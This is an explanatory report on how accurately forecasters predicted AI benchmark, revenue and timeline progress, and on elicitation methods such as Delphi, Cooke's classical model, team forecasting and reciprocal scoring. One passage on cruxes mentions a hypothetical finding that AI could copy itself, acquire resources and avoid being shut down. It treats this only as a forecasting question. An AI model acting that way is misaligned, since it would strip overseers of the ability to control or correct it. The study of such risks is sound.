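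LEAP's panelists also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment gives the median forecasts as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026 the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on the test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a blog post by a forecaster who works with a company that builds such systems. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, according to the Hindustan Times. The public's date already looks too late, though AI had only matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, and the human scores there come from 2024, when people answered different questions.

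### A group that was about right

Todd's scoring leaves out a large survey whose respondents mostly anticipated benchmark progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a questionnaire by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, around the start of 2025. The organisers found most of them through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so the group was far more confident of rapid progress than AI researchers in general.

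| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

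The AI Digest group expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP, expected 32% by the end of 2026. Some of the AI Digest group's success was due to timing. Just before its survey closed, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, and those made after it were slightly too high.

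Respondents could also give ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% of the time for Cybench, which is reasonable calibration, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

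Respondents did no better than chance at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives these forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

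Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, graded her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had predicted benchmark scores somewhat too high and revenue far too low. She points out that this is the opposite of the usual complaint that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its creators to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measured change with the change in the scenario and found AI progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%.

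These averages combine very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace that the project's model implied, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published by mistake. The 65% comes from averaging by category, while a plain average over all predictions gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so others can redo the calculation.

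*AI 2027* has since looked better on revenue. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. He considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though progress has mostly been slower than it described.

Todd thinks company leaders were also too optimistic, but "only a little". He estimates that things they said would happen in six months took six to 18. An error of up to a year matters little for near-term plans, but it can make the wait three times as long as predicted. If leaders were wrong by the same factor about something they expected in four years, it could take 12. Nobody knows whether their errors grow in this way, and a few predictions about coding tools and revenue are too little evidence to tell. Another optimist, Google's former chief executive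 Eric Schmidt, did well with his July 2025 prediction of rapid advances in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public most of all. LEAP, the XPT and the AI Impacts surveys all support this for test scores, and nearly every group underestimated revenue. But Epoch AI's results show that a self-selected crowd with short timelines was roughly right about benchmarks in 2025. The most aggressive published scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.

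The date of the grading also biases the results towards Todd's conclusion. Suppose one forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of three hours, another was ten hours, and AI had reached six by October. The first forecast is already wrong, but nobody can mark the second wrong until January. Grading before the deadline can therefore identify only the forecasts that were too slow. Armstrong and Sotala's list had the opposite problem, since a missed deadline can only show that a prediction was too early. The forecasts that AI has already passed were still too slow, but they may turn out to be a smaller share of the errors than they now appear. Todd expects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

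The errors are also related, as they were in the XPT. Training models to reason better raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and better programming tools brought in much of the revenue. Ten underestimates with a common cause show that forecasters misjudged that cause, but they are much weaker evidence about whether forecasters will misjudge the next ten years.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports that it hasn't. That was a fairly easy forecast, because national economies seldom change much in 18 months. Still, anyone who inferred large effects on jobs from AI's rising test scores would have been wrong. The AI Digest respondents made a similar mistake when they expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold. The main exception is revenue, which measures what customers are willing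 to pay and grew faster than almost anyone predicted.

### Would a trend line have done better?

In the XPT, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but the no-change rule would have done very badly on the Olympiad question.

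Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, held in 2018 and 2019, forecasts on resolved questions had an average Brier score of 0.146. People can clearly improve on the crudest rules when they forecast AI, but Laplace's rule is much easier to beat than a well-chosen trend line.

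Forecasts on LEAP's questions depend on which trend the forecaster extends. Todd writes that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then stayed on the new trend. If time horizons double every four months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, they will reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast six hours, which he thinks is on track. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which fits the older trend of doubling every seven months.

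Forecasts also depend on whether a trend is extended as a straight line or as steady doubling. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line gives 6% a year later and 8% the year after, while doubling gives 8% and then 16%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he fully appreciated this. Because a score cannot exceed 100%, a forecaster also has to decide when it will level off. Many AI Digest respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to make the usual quick climb to about 90%, but progress stopped short of that.

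Extrapolating past trends worked well for predicting AI's forecasting ability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extended ForecastBench's results had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027, at least a year before the median superforecaster's date. Extrapolation did badly on revenue, which had been growing two- or threefold a year but then grew nearly fivefold. Someone who had extended the post-2024 trend on every benchmark would probably have beaten most of LEAP's panel, but few people committed to that rule in advance, and it is easy to pick the right trend once the results are known.

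### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

If accurate short-run forecasters shared a view of the distant future, that would be a reason to take it more seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute tested for this in the XPT and found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The test could have missed a modest link, because it used so few questions and most of them were unrelated to AI.

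One measure of skill did correlate with long-run views. XPT participants also predicted each other's answers, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave much lower estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave 0.4% and the worst fifth 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments and had good reason to reject them. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and that alone could produce the result. People with typical estimates would then predict others' answers better than people with extreme estimates, regardless of who is right about extinction.

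These results concern risk rather than timelines. Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents by when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

Benchmark questions may be unable to distinguish between the two groups, even in principle. Eli Lifland expects AGI soon, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much progress towards AGI they think a high score indicates. If they agree on next year's scores, those scores cannot show which of them is right. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, adds that people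 become good at short-run forecasting through many rounds of prediction and correction, which questions decades away don't allow.

The XPT's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI experts at 9%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he has, and both below 0.01 if he hasn't.

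## Experiments on elicitation and discussion

People who design surveys or panels on AI have to choose how to ask for forecasts long before anyone can check them against outcomes. Researchers have tested ways of asking in fields with faster feedback, such as food safety and world politics, and some methods clearly improve forecasts. Whether these methods also improve forecasts of AI timelines depends on why they work. For example, sharing the week's news helps forecasters with a question that closes next month, but not much with one about 2050.

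### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' judgements without a meeting. A facilitator sends the same questions to all the experts, who answer privately and give reasons. The facilitator then sends back a summary without names, usually the median, the range of the middle half of the answers and the main arguments, and may ask experts with unusual answers to explain them. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much. The last round's median usually becomes the group's forecast.

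Anonymity stops people from deferring to the most famous person in the group, but they may still defer to the median. Suppose five experts predict that AGI will arrive in 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2090. If the experts with the earliest and latest dates each move halfway to the median of 2045, the range shrinks from 55 years to about 28, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Agreement after several rounds is therefore not evidence of accuracy.

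The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts discuss a question without requiring them to agree. Each expert first studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula, often a simple average. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that discussion before an elicitation can clear up ambiguity but also exposes the group to dominating personalities and other group biases.

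Clearing up ambiguity might be especially useful for AI timelines, since AI Impacts' respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. A facilitator could have found out whether they were picturing different events. But that conversation would take far longer than a 15-minute survey, and it would be impractical to hold with all 2,778 respondents.

### Cooke's classical model

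Delphi and the simplest form of IDEA count every expert equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised the classical model to give more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of "seed" questions from the experts' field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, say there are usually about ten. For each seed question and each question of real interest, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

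If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. For *N* seed questions, the model measures the mismatch as

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where the *p*s are these four expected shares, the *s*s are the shares that actually occurred, and Σ means adding up over the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability, from a standard statistical table, that a perfectly calibrated expert would have at least this large a mismatch by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, which the organisers then scale so that all the weights add up to 100%. They can also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is too low.

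Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, and Expert B gives much narrower ranges than Expert A.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the lowest value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the lowest and the middle | 4 | 3 |
| Between the middle and the highest | 5 | 4 |
| Above the highest value | 0 | 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.63 |
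| Weight | 52% | 48% |

If A gives an AI milestone a 20% chance by 2035 and B gives it 60%, the combined forecast is 0.52 × 20% + 0.48 × 60% = 39%, almost the same as a plain average. Overconfidence sharply reduces an expert's weight in this model, and narrow ranges can't make up for it. If six of the ten true answers had fallen outside B's ranges, three on each side, instead of three in total, his calibration score would be about 0.002 and his weight less than 1%, so the combined forecast would be about 20%.

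Many experts would do badly on such a test. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model from 2006 to early 2015.

The main evidence for the model comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Scoring experts on the same questions that set their weights would overstate the model's performance, so Cooke and his colleagues held some questions back for testing. With ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight to set the weights and keep two for testing. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted combination had a better average score on the held-back questions than an equal-weight combination. If weighting made no difference,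 a result that lopsided would happen about once in five million tries. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as the weighted combinations' average calibration score was a little lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting.

Cooke and his co-authors also report that weighting improved best guesses by 65%, meaning that averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large. The full method therefore cut the typical error by about 39%. Most of that reduction came from combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty with equal weights and taking the middle of the result, which alone cut the error by about 32%. Weighting the experts then cut the remaining error by roughly 12%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. Their middle values averaged 533, while the middle of their combined distribution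 was close to the true figure of 200.

The simpler change is easy to apply to AI timelines. Suppose one forecaster's range for AGI is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2060 to 2080. Averaging the endpoints gives 2044 to 2056, a period that both consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, keeps both views.

Weighting forecasters is harder, because it assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to transfer to another, and recommend seed questions in the same format as the questions of interest and, ideally, from the same field. For AGI, the closest available seed questions are about next year's benchmark scores or revenue. When AI Digest asked such questions for 2025, respondents who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as those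 who expected it late. Weighting respondents by their accuracy on those questions would probably have changed the group's date very little.

The calibration score also treats seed questions as independent tests. On AI benchmarks, one misjudgement about a new training method can put all ten true answers above an expert's ranges, and the formula would count it as ten separate failures. Organisers could reduce this problem by adding questions about chips, spending and adoption, but those would test skills less closely related to AGI.

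### The Good Judgment Project

Unlike Cooke's studies, which show how to combine judgements, the Good Judgment Project tested how to improve them. Its researchers competed with four other university groups in a forecasting tournament on world politics run by the American intelligence agencies, and randomly assigned participants to different ways of working. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the first two years, September 2011 to April 2013, which covered 199 questions.

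Some participants got about 45 minutes of training in probability, in which they learned to use comparison classes, average several estimates, extend trends where possible and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others in online teams of up to 25 people in the first year and 15 in the second. In the second year, the researchers also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

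The table shows the average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and her co-authors use a scale that doubles the score of a yes-or-no forecast, so the figures here are half of theirs. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
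| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and both together by 28%. Superforecasters scored about half as much as untrained people working alone, but the comparison wasn't randomised, because the researchers had chosen the superforecasters for their accuracy. The comparison also can't separate the effect of choosing good forecasters from the effect of letting them work together.

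In the first year, the project also had some people work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, which is similar to a Delphi summary without the reasons. They were more accurate than people who couldn't see others' forecasts, but less accurate than teams, whose members could exchange articles and criticise each other's arguments. Within teams, people who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was only about 0.2. These results are evidence against the idea that forecasters should always work independently so that their errors cancel out.

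The benefit of training and teamwork was smaller for forecasts made longer before the answer was known. Trained teams' scores were 38% lower (lower is better) than those of untrained individuals in a question's last week, but only 13% lower in its first week, when untrained individuals barely beat a coin toss. In the first year, the differences were 39% in the last week and 20% in the first. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so first-week forecasts usually covered only the next few months.

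Part of the late advantage may come from following the news. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But Mellers and colleagues found that training and teamwork still helped after they allowed for when people forecast and how often they updated, so better reasoning probably played a part too. Someone forecasting AGI can use a comparison class or question a teammate's assumptions, but she can't wait until the last week to see how things are going.

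A good forecasting procedure can also do worse than a bad one on a single question. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as months passed without such an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The arrival of AGI is also a single question, so its outcome could make a bad procedure look good.

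The project's best formula for combining forecasts gave some people more weight, discounted old forecasts and pushed the average away from 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then sees an independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces should say about 93%, because the odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. If all three had seen the same piece of evidence, 70% would already be right. AI forecasters who rely on the same METR chart are closer to the second case, so pushing their average towards 0% or 100% could easily make it worse.

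### Months of argument about AI

The XPT applied some of these methods to questions about AI, and its participants forecast alone and then in teams. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, although both groups had an incentive to share their best arguments.

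Views within each group changed. Hadshar reports how the standard deviation of forecasts on two AI questions changed over the tournament.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | Down 42% | Up 207% |
| When will advanced AI arrive? | Down 38% | Up 35% |

The 207% rise is based on answers from only five AI experts, so one or two of them could have produced the whole change. For example, if five people answer 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%, and the last one changes her answer to 29%, the standard deviation triples. The figures for superforecasters are more reliable because they come from around 30 people.

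The figures also don't show whether discussion made anyone more accurate. Superforecasters may have converged because they found good arguments or because they deferred to each other. Their forecasts on the tournament's AI benchmarks were worse than a coin toss, so their discussions did not prevent a large shared error. The XPT had no randomly chosen group that worked without discussion, so nobody knows whether the superforecasters would have done even worse alone.

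### The adversarial collaboration

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

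Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little influence on that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

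The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their continued disagreement. Ezra Karger, who helped run the project, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But the participants came from groups chosen because they disagreed strongly, and the people most willing to spend weeks on such a project may be unusually attached to their views. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how a typical AI researcher would respond to the same arguments.

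The groups disagreed less about timelines than about risk, at least for one milestone. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

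In these answers, the two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after the arrival of what the institute calls powerful AI. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The skeptics generally started by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, and was more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

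Failing to change opponents' minds isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected scholars' accounts of their own adversarial research collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run a study together and look at the result, whereas the participants in the AI project were arguing about what would happen by 2100.

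### Cruxes and conditional questions

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change their estimates. They preferred questions that would resolve by 2030. To measure a crux, the institute asks participants what they would believe if an event happened and what they would believe if it didn't. If a participant is consistent, the average of her two answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, equals her current estimate. In one of the institute's examples, a participant thinks catastrophe is 25% likely and an event has a 20% chance of happening. The event would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Her answers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

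This arithmetic means that a crux can't be expected to narrow the gap between two people who agree on how likely it is, as long as neither's forecast overtakes the other's. Suppose Ann gives AGI a 70% chance by 2040 and Ben gives it 10%. They both think it 50% likely that AI will carry out month-long research projects by 2028. If it does, Ann will raise her forecast to 90% and Ben will raise his to 15%. If it doesn't, she will lower hers to 50% and he will lower his to 5%. The gap between them will be either 75 or 45 points, which averages to 60, the same as now.

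Now suppose Ann thinks the event 80% likely and Ben thinks it 20% likely. If it happens, she moves to 80% and he moves to 30%. If it doesn't, she moves to 30% and he moves to 5%. Both sets of answers are consistent, and the gap between them shrinks to 50 points if the event happens and 25 if it doesn't. Whoever made the worse short-run forecast will have to revise their estimate more.

The institute found few such cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. According to Karger, the skeptics thought this finding about 1% likely, but it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many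 AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

The search for cruxes is therefore more useful for understanding why the argument stalled than for settling it. Most of the questions won't resolve until 2030. The institute also did not measure how the cruxes relate to each other, so if several came true together, their combined effect might be larger or smaller than their separate effects suggest.

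The Conditional Trees project uses AI experts' forecasts to link forecasting questions in a sequence. In a simple tree for AGI, forecasters might first consider whether AI can do month-long research projects by 2028, then whether AI research speeds up in each case, and finally give the chance of AGI on every branch. Three yes-or-no questions create eight branches, so forecasters have to imagine eight situations and answer consistently across them, which is much harder than naming a year.

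### METR's pilot study

Conditional questions worked better in a small study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute on the effects of faster AI research. METR (2025) surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

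The forecasters then gave the chance of such a speed-up in several hypothetical cases. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the median expert put the chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. The gap between the two groups fell from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that observing this ability would resolve most of the disagreement.

However, nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. If experts see month-long projects as an important step towards faster progress, it's odd that their median rose by only half a point. The small sample may explain this, since the median of eight answers depends only on the middle two, and the other six experts could have changed their minds without affecting it.

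Other conditions were less useful. High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would change neither group's forecasts much because many forecasters already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts found that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group would think a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more skeptical.

The groups also disagreed about what would follow. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up, but a gap remained. Most experts took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. Part of the disagreement was therefore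 about what the condition meant, as in the surveys on HLMI and FAOL.

METR calls the results only suggestive, because there were few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but this doesn't settle the main question either, because the estimate concerned one company's benchmark scores and the pilot asked about effective compute.

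### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider ordinary tournaments badly suited to forecasting existential risks, partly because feedback is slow. For its long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's answers. In a simple version, organisers split forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

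With this method, organisers can pay people as soon as everyone has answered, instead of waiting decades. But it works only if people expect each other to report what the evidence suggests.

Suppose every member of both groups privately gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, but thinks the others will say 20%. Under a squared-error rule, each person expects a penalty of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 for reporting 50% and none for reporting 20%. Everyone therefore reports 20%, every penalty is zero, and the published forecast is 20% even though everyone believes 50%. Forecasters could converge in the same way on a well-known figure, such as the Metaculus date, because each expects the others to report it.

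The risk is greatest for people with unusual evidence. Someone who has seen an unreleased model may have good reason to expect AGI sooner, but she will lose money by using that evidence if the other group hasn't seen the model. Organisers can ask separately for her own belief, but reciprocal scoring gives her no incentive to work hard on that answer.

Researchers can test the method on questions that resolve soon by paying one group for accuracy and another for predicting their peers' answers. Success would be encouraging but wouldn't fully establish that the method works for AGI. People forecasting next month's election can expect their peers to have read the polls, while people forecasting AGI may know their peers' opinions much better than the evidence.

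### What a test against a rough method would need

A procedure that beats a quick survey may not beat a trend line. To test both for AI, organisers would have to fix a rough rule for extending the trend before the questions open, including which years of data it uses and whether it assumes steady doubling. They would then randomly assign forecasters to a short survey, a Delphi exercise, a team discussion or some other procedure, and compare each group's combined Brier score with the rule's score on the same questions.

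The test would need many questions. Suppose the rule averages 0.20, a discussion group averages 0.17, and the difference between them varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. On *N* independent questions, chance would typically shift the average difference by 0.15/√*N*. For the gain of 0.03 to be twice that size, *N* must be 100. If the 100 questions fall into 20 clusters of five, and the questions in each cluster share a cause, they may provide little more information than 20 independent questions. The XPT has four resolved AI benchmarks, which is far too few for this test.

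Some existing studies cover parts of this test. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned their procedures, but they asked about world politics and compared groups with each other. The XPT's medians had no clear advantage over a trend rule, but most of the resolved questions were not about AI, and everyone went through the same procedure. The Metaculus comparison used only Laplace's rule as a baseline, which is easier to beat than a trend line. None of these comparisons shows that Delphi, IDEA or structured argument makes forecasts about AI more accurate than a good trend line.

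AI assistants will complicate the comparison. They can easily find base rates, check arithmetic and raise objections, and they might also help opponents design tests of their disagreement. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI this way in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, which concerned a scientific dispute unrelated to forecasting. But since AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on some tests, a person who improves with an assistant may just be copying it. Organisers would have to score the assistant's own forecasts too, and check whether the person adds anything to them.

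LEAP's organisers could run much of this test, since they already ask a standing panel new questions about once a month. They could randomly assign some panelists to see other people's answers, some to discuss the question, and the rest to work alone. Better accuracy on questions about the next year would not show how well the same procedure works for 2050, but there would be little reason to trust a procedure over 25 years if it could not beat a trend line over one.

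## How far agreement among forecasters counts as evidence

Most methods of forecasting AGI have given earlier dates since 2020. The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 to 2033, and AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2042 in two and a half years. Cotra's biological anchors report gave 2050, but analysts who use newer data in similar models get about 2030. Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND report that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". They rate the shift as a highly robust signal but any specific date as a weak one.

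How much the agreement adds depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each of three methods was certain to shift to earlier dates if AGI is nearer than people thought in 2020, and had an even chance of doing so if it is not. If AGI is no nearer and the methods are independent, all three will shift earlier one time in eight, so their agreement multiplies the odds that AGI is nearer by eight. If the same news moves them all together, they will do so half the time, and their agreement only doubles the odds.

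### What the methods share

The methods rely on much of the same information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that ChatGPT's release significantly changed how experts saw AI progress, and everyone else who forecasts AI saw the release too. The AI Futures Project's model takes METR's time horizons as an input and also depends on the judgement of Lifland and colleagues. LEAP's organisers show the same time horizons to their panelists.

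Forecasts have also moved later together. 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus median rose by two years in the year to February 2026. Kokotajlo also pushed his date back during 2025, but in 2026 he and Lifland moved to earlier dates.

Sarma and colleagues offer a European policy assessment as further support. They call it independent, but they also say it reviewed "the same evidence", and RAND published both reports. In their acknowledgements, they thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters whose work they review. Asking them for comments was sensible, but it shows how small the field is. Sarma and colleagues later warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to "correlated errors", and that apparent convergence may reflect "shared blind spots". They don't reconcile these warnings with their headline finding.

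If ChatGPT showed that AI was further along than forecasters had thought, each forecaster was right to choose an earlier date, even though they were all responding to the same evidence. A second person who studies the same evidence can also catch a mistake in the first person's reading of it. But three forecasts that moved because of ChatGPT are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Some of the movement may come from changes in who is forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* notes that this alone can move a group's date, so it follows individuals who have given at least two dates. LEAP's standing panel avoids the problem, but Metaculus's membership changes all the time.

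### What shared errors do to an average

Treat each forecast as the true date plus an error. Suppose every error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The sum of *n* errors has a variance of *n*σ² from the individual errors, plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

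σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

For 100 forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.505σ². Two independent forecasters would give 0.5σ², so the hundred provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. The table shows the equivalent number of independent forecasters for other group sizes and correlations. The last row uses the number of people who replied to the AI Impacts survey in 2023.

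| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
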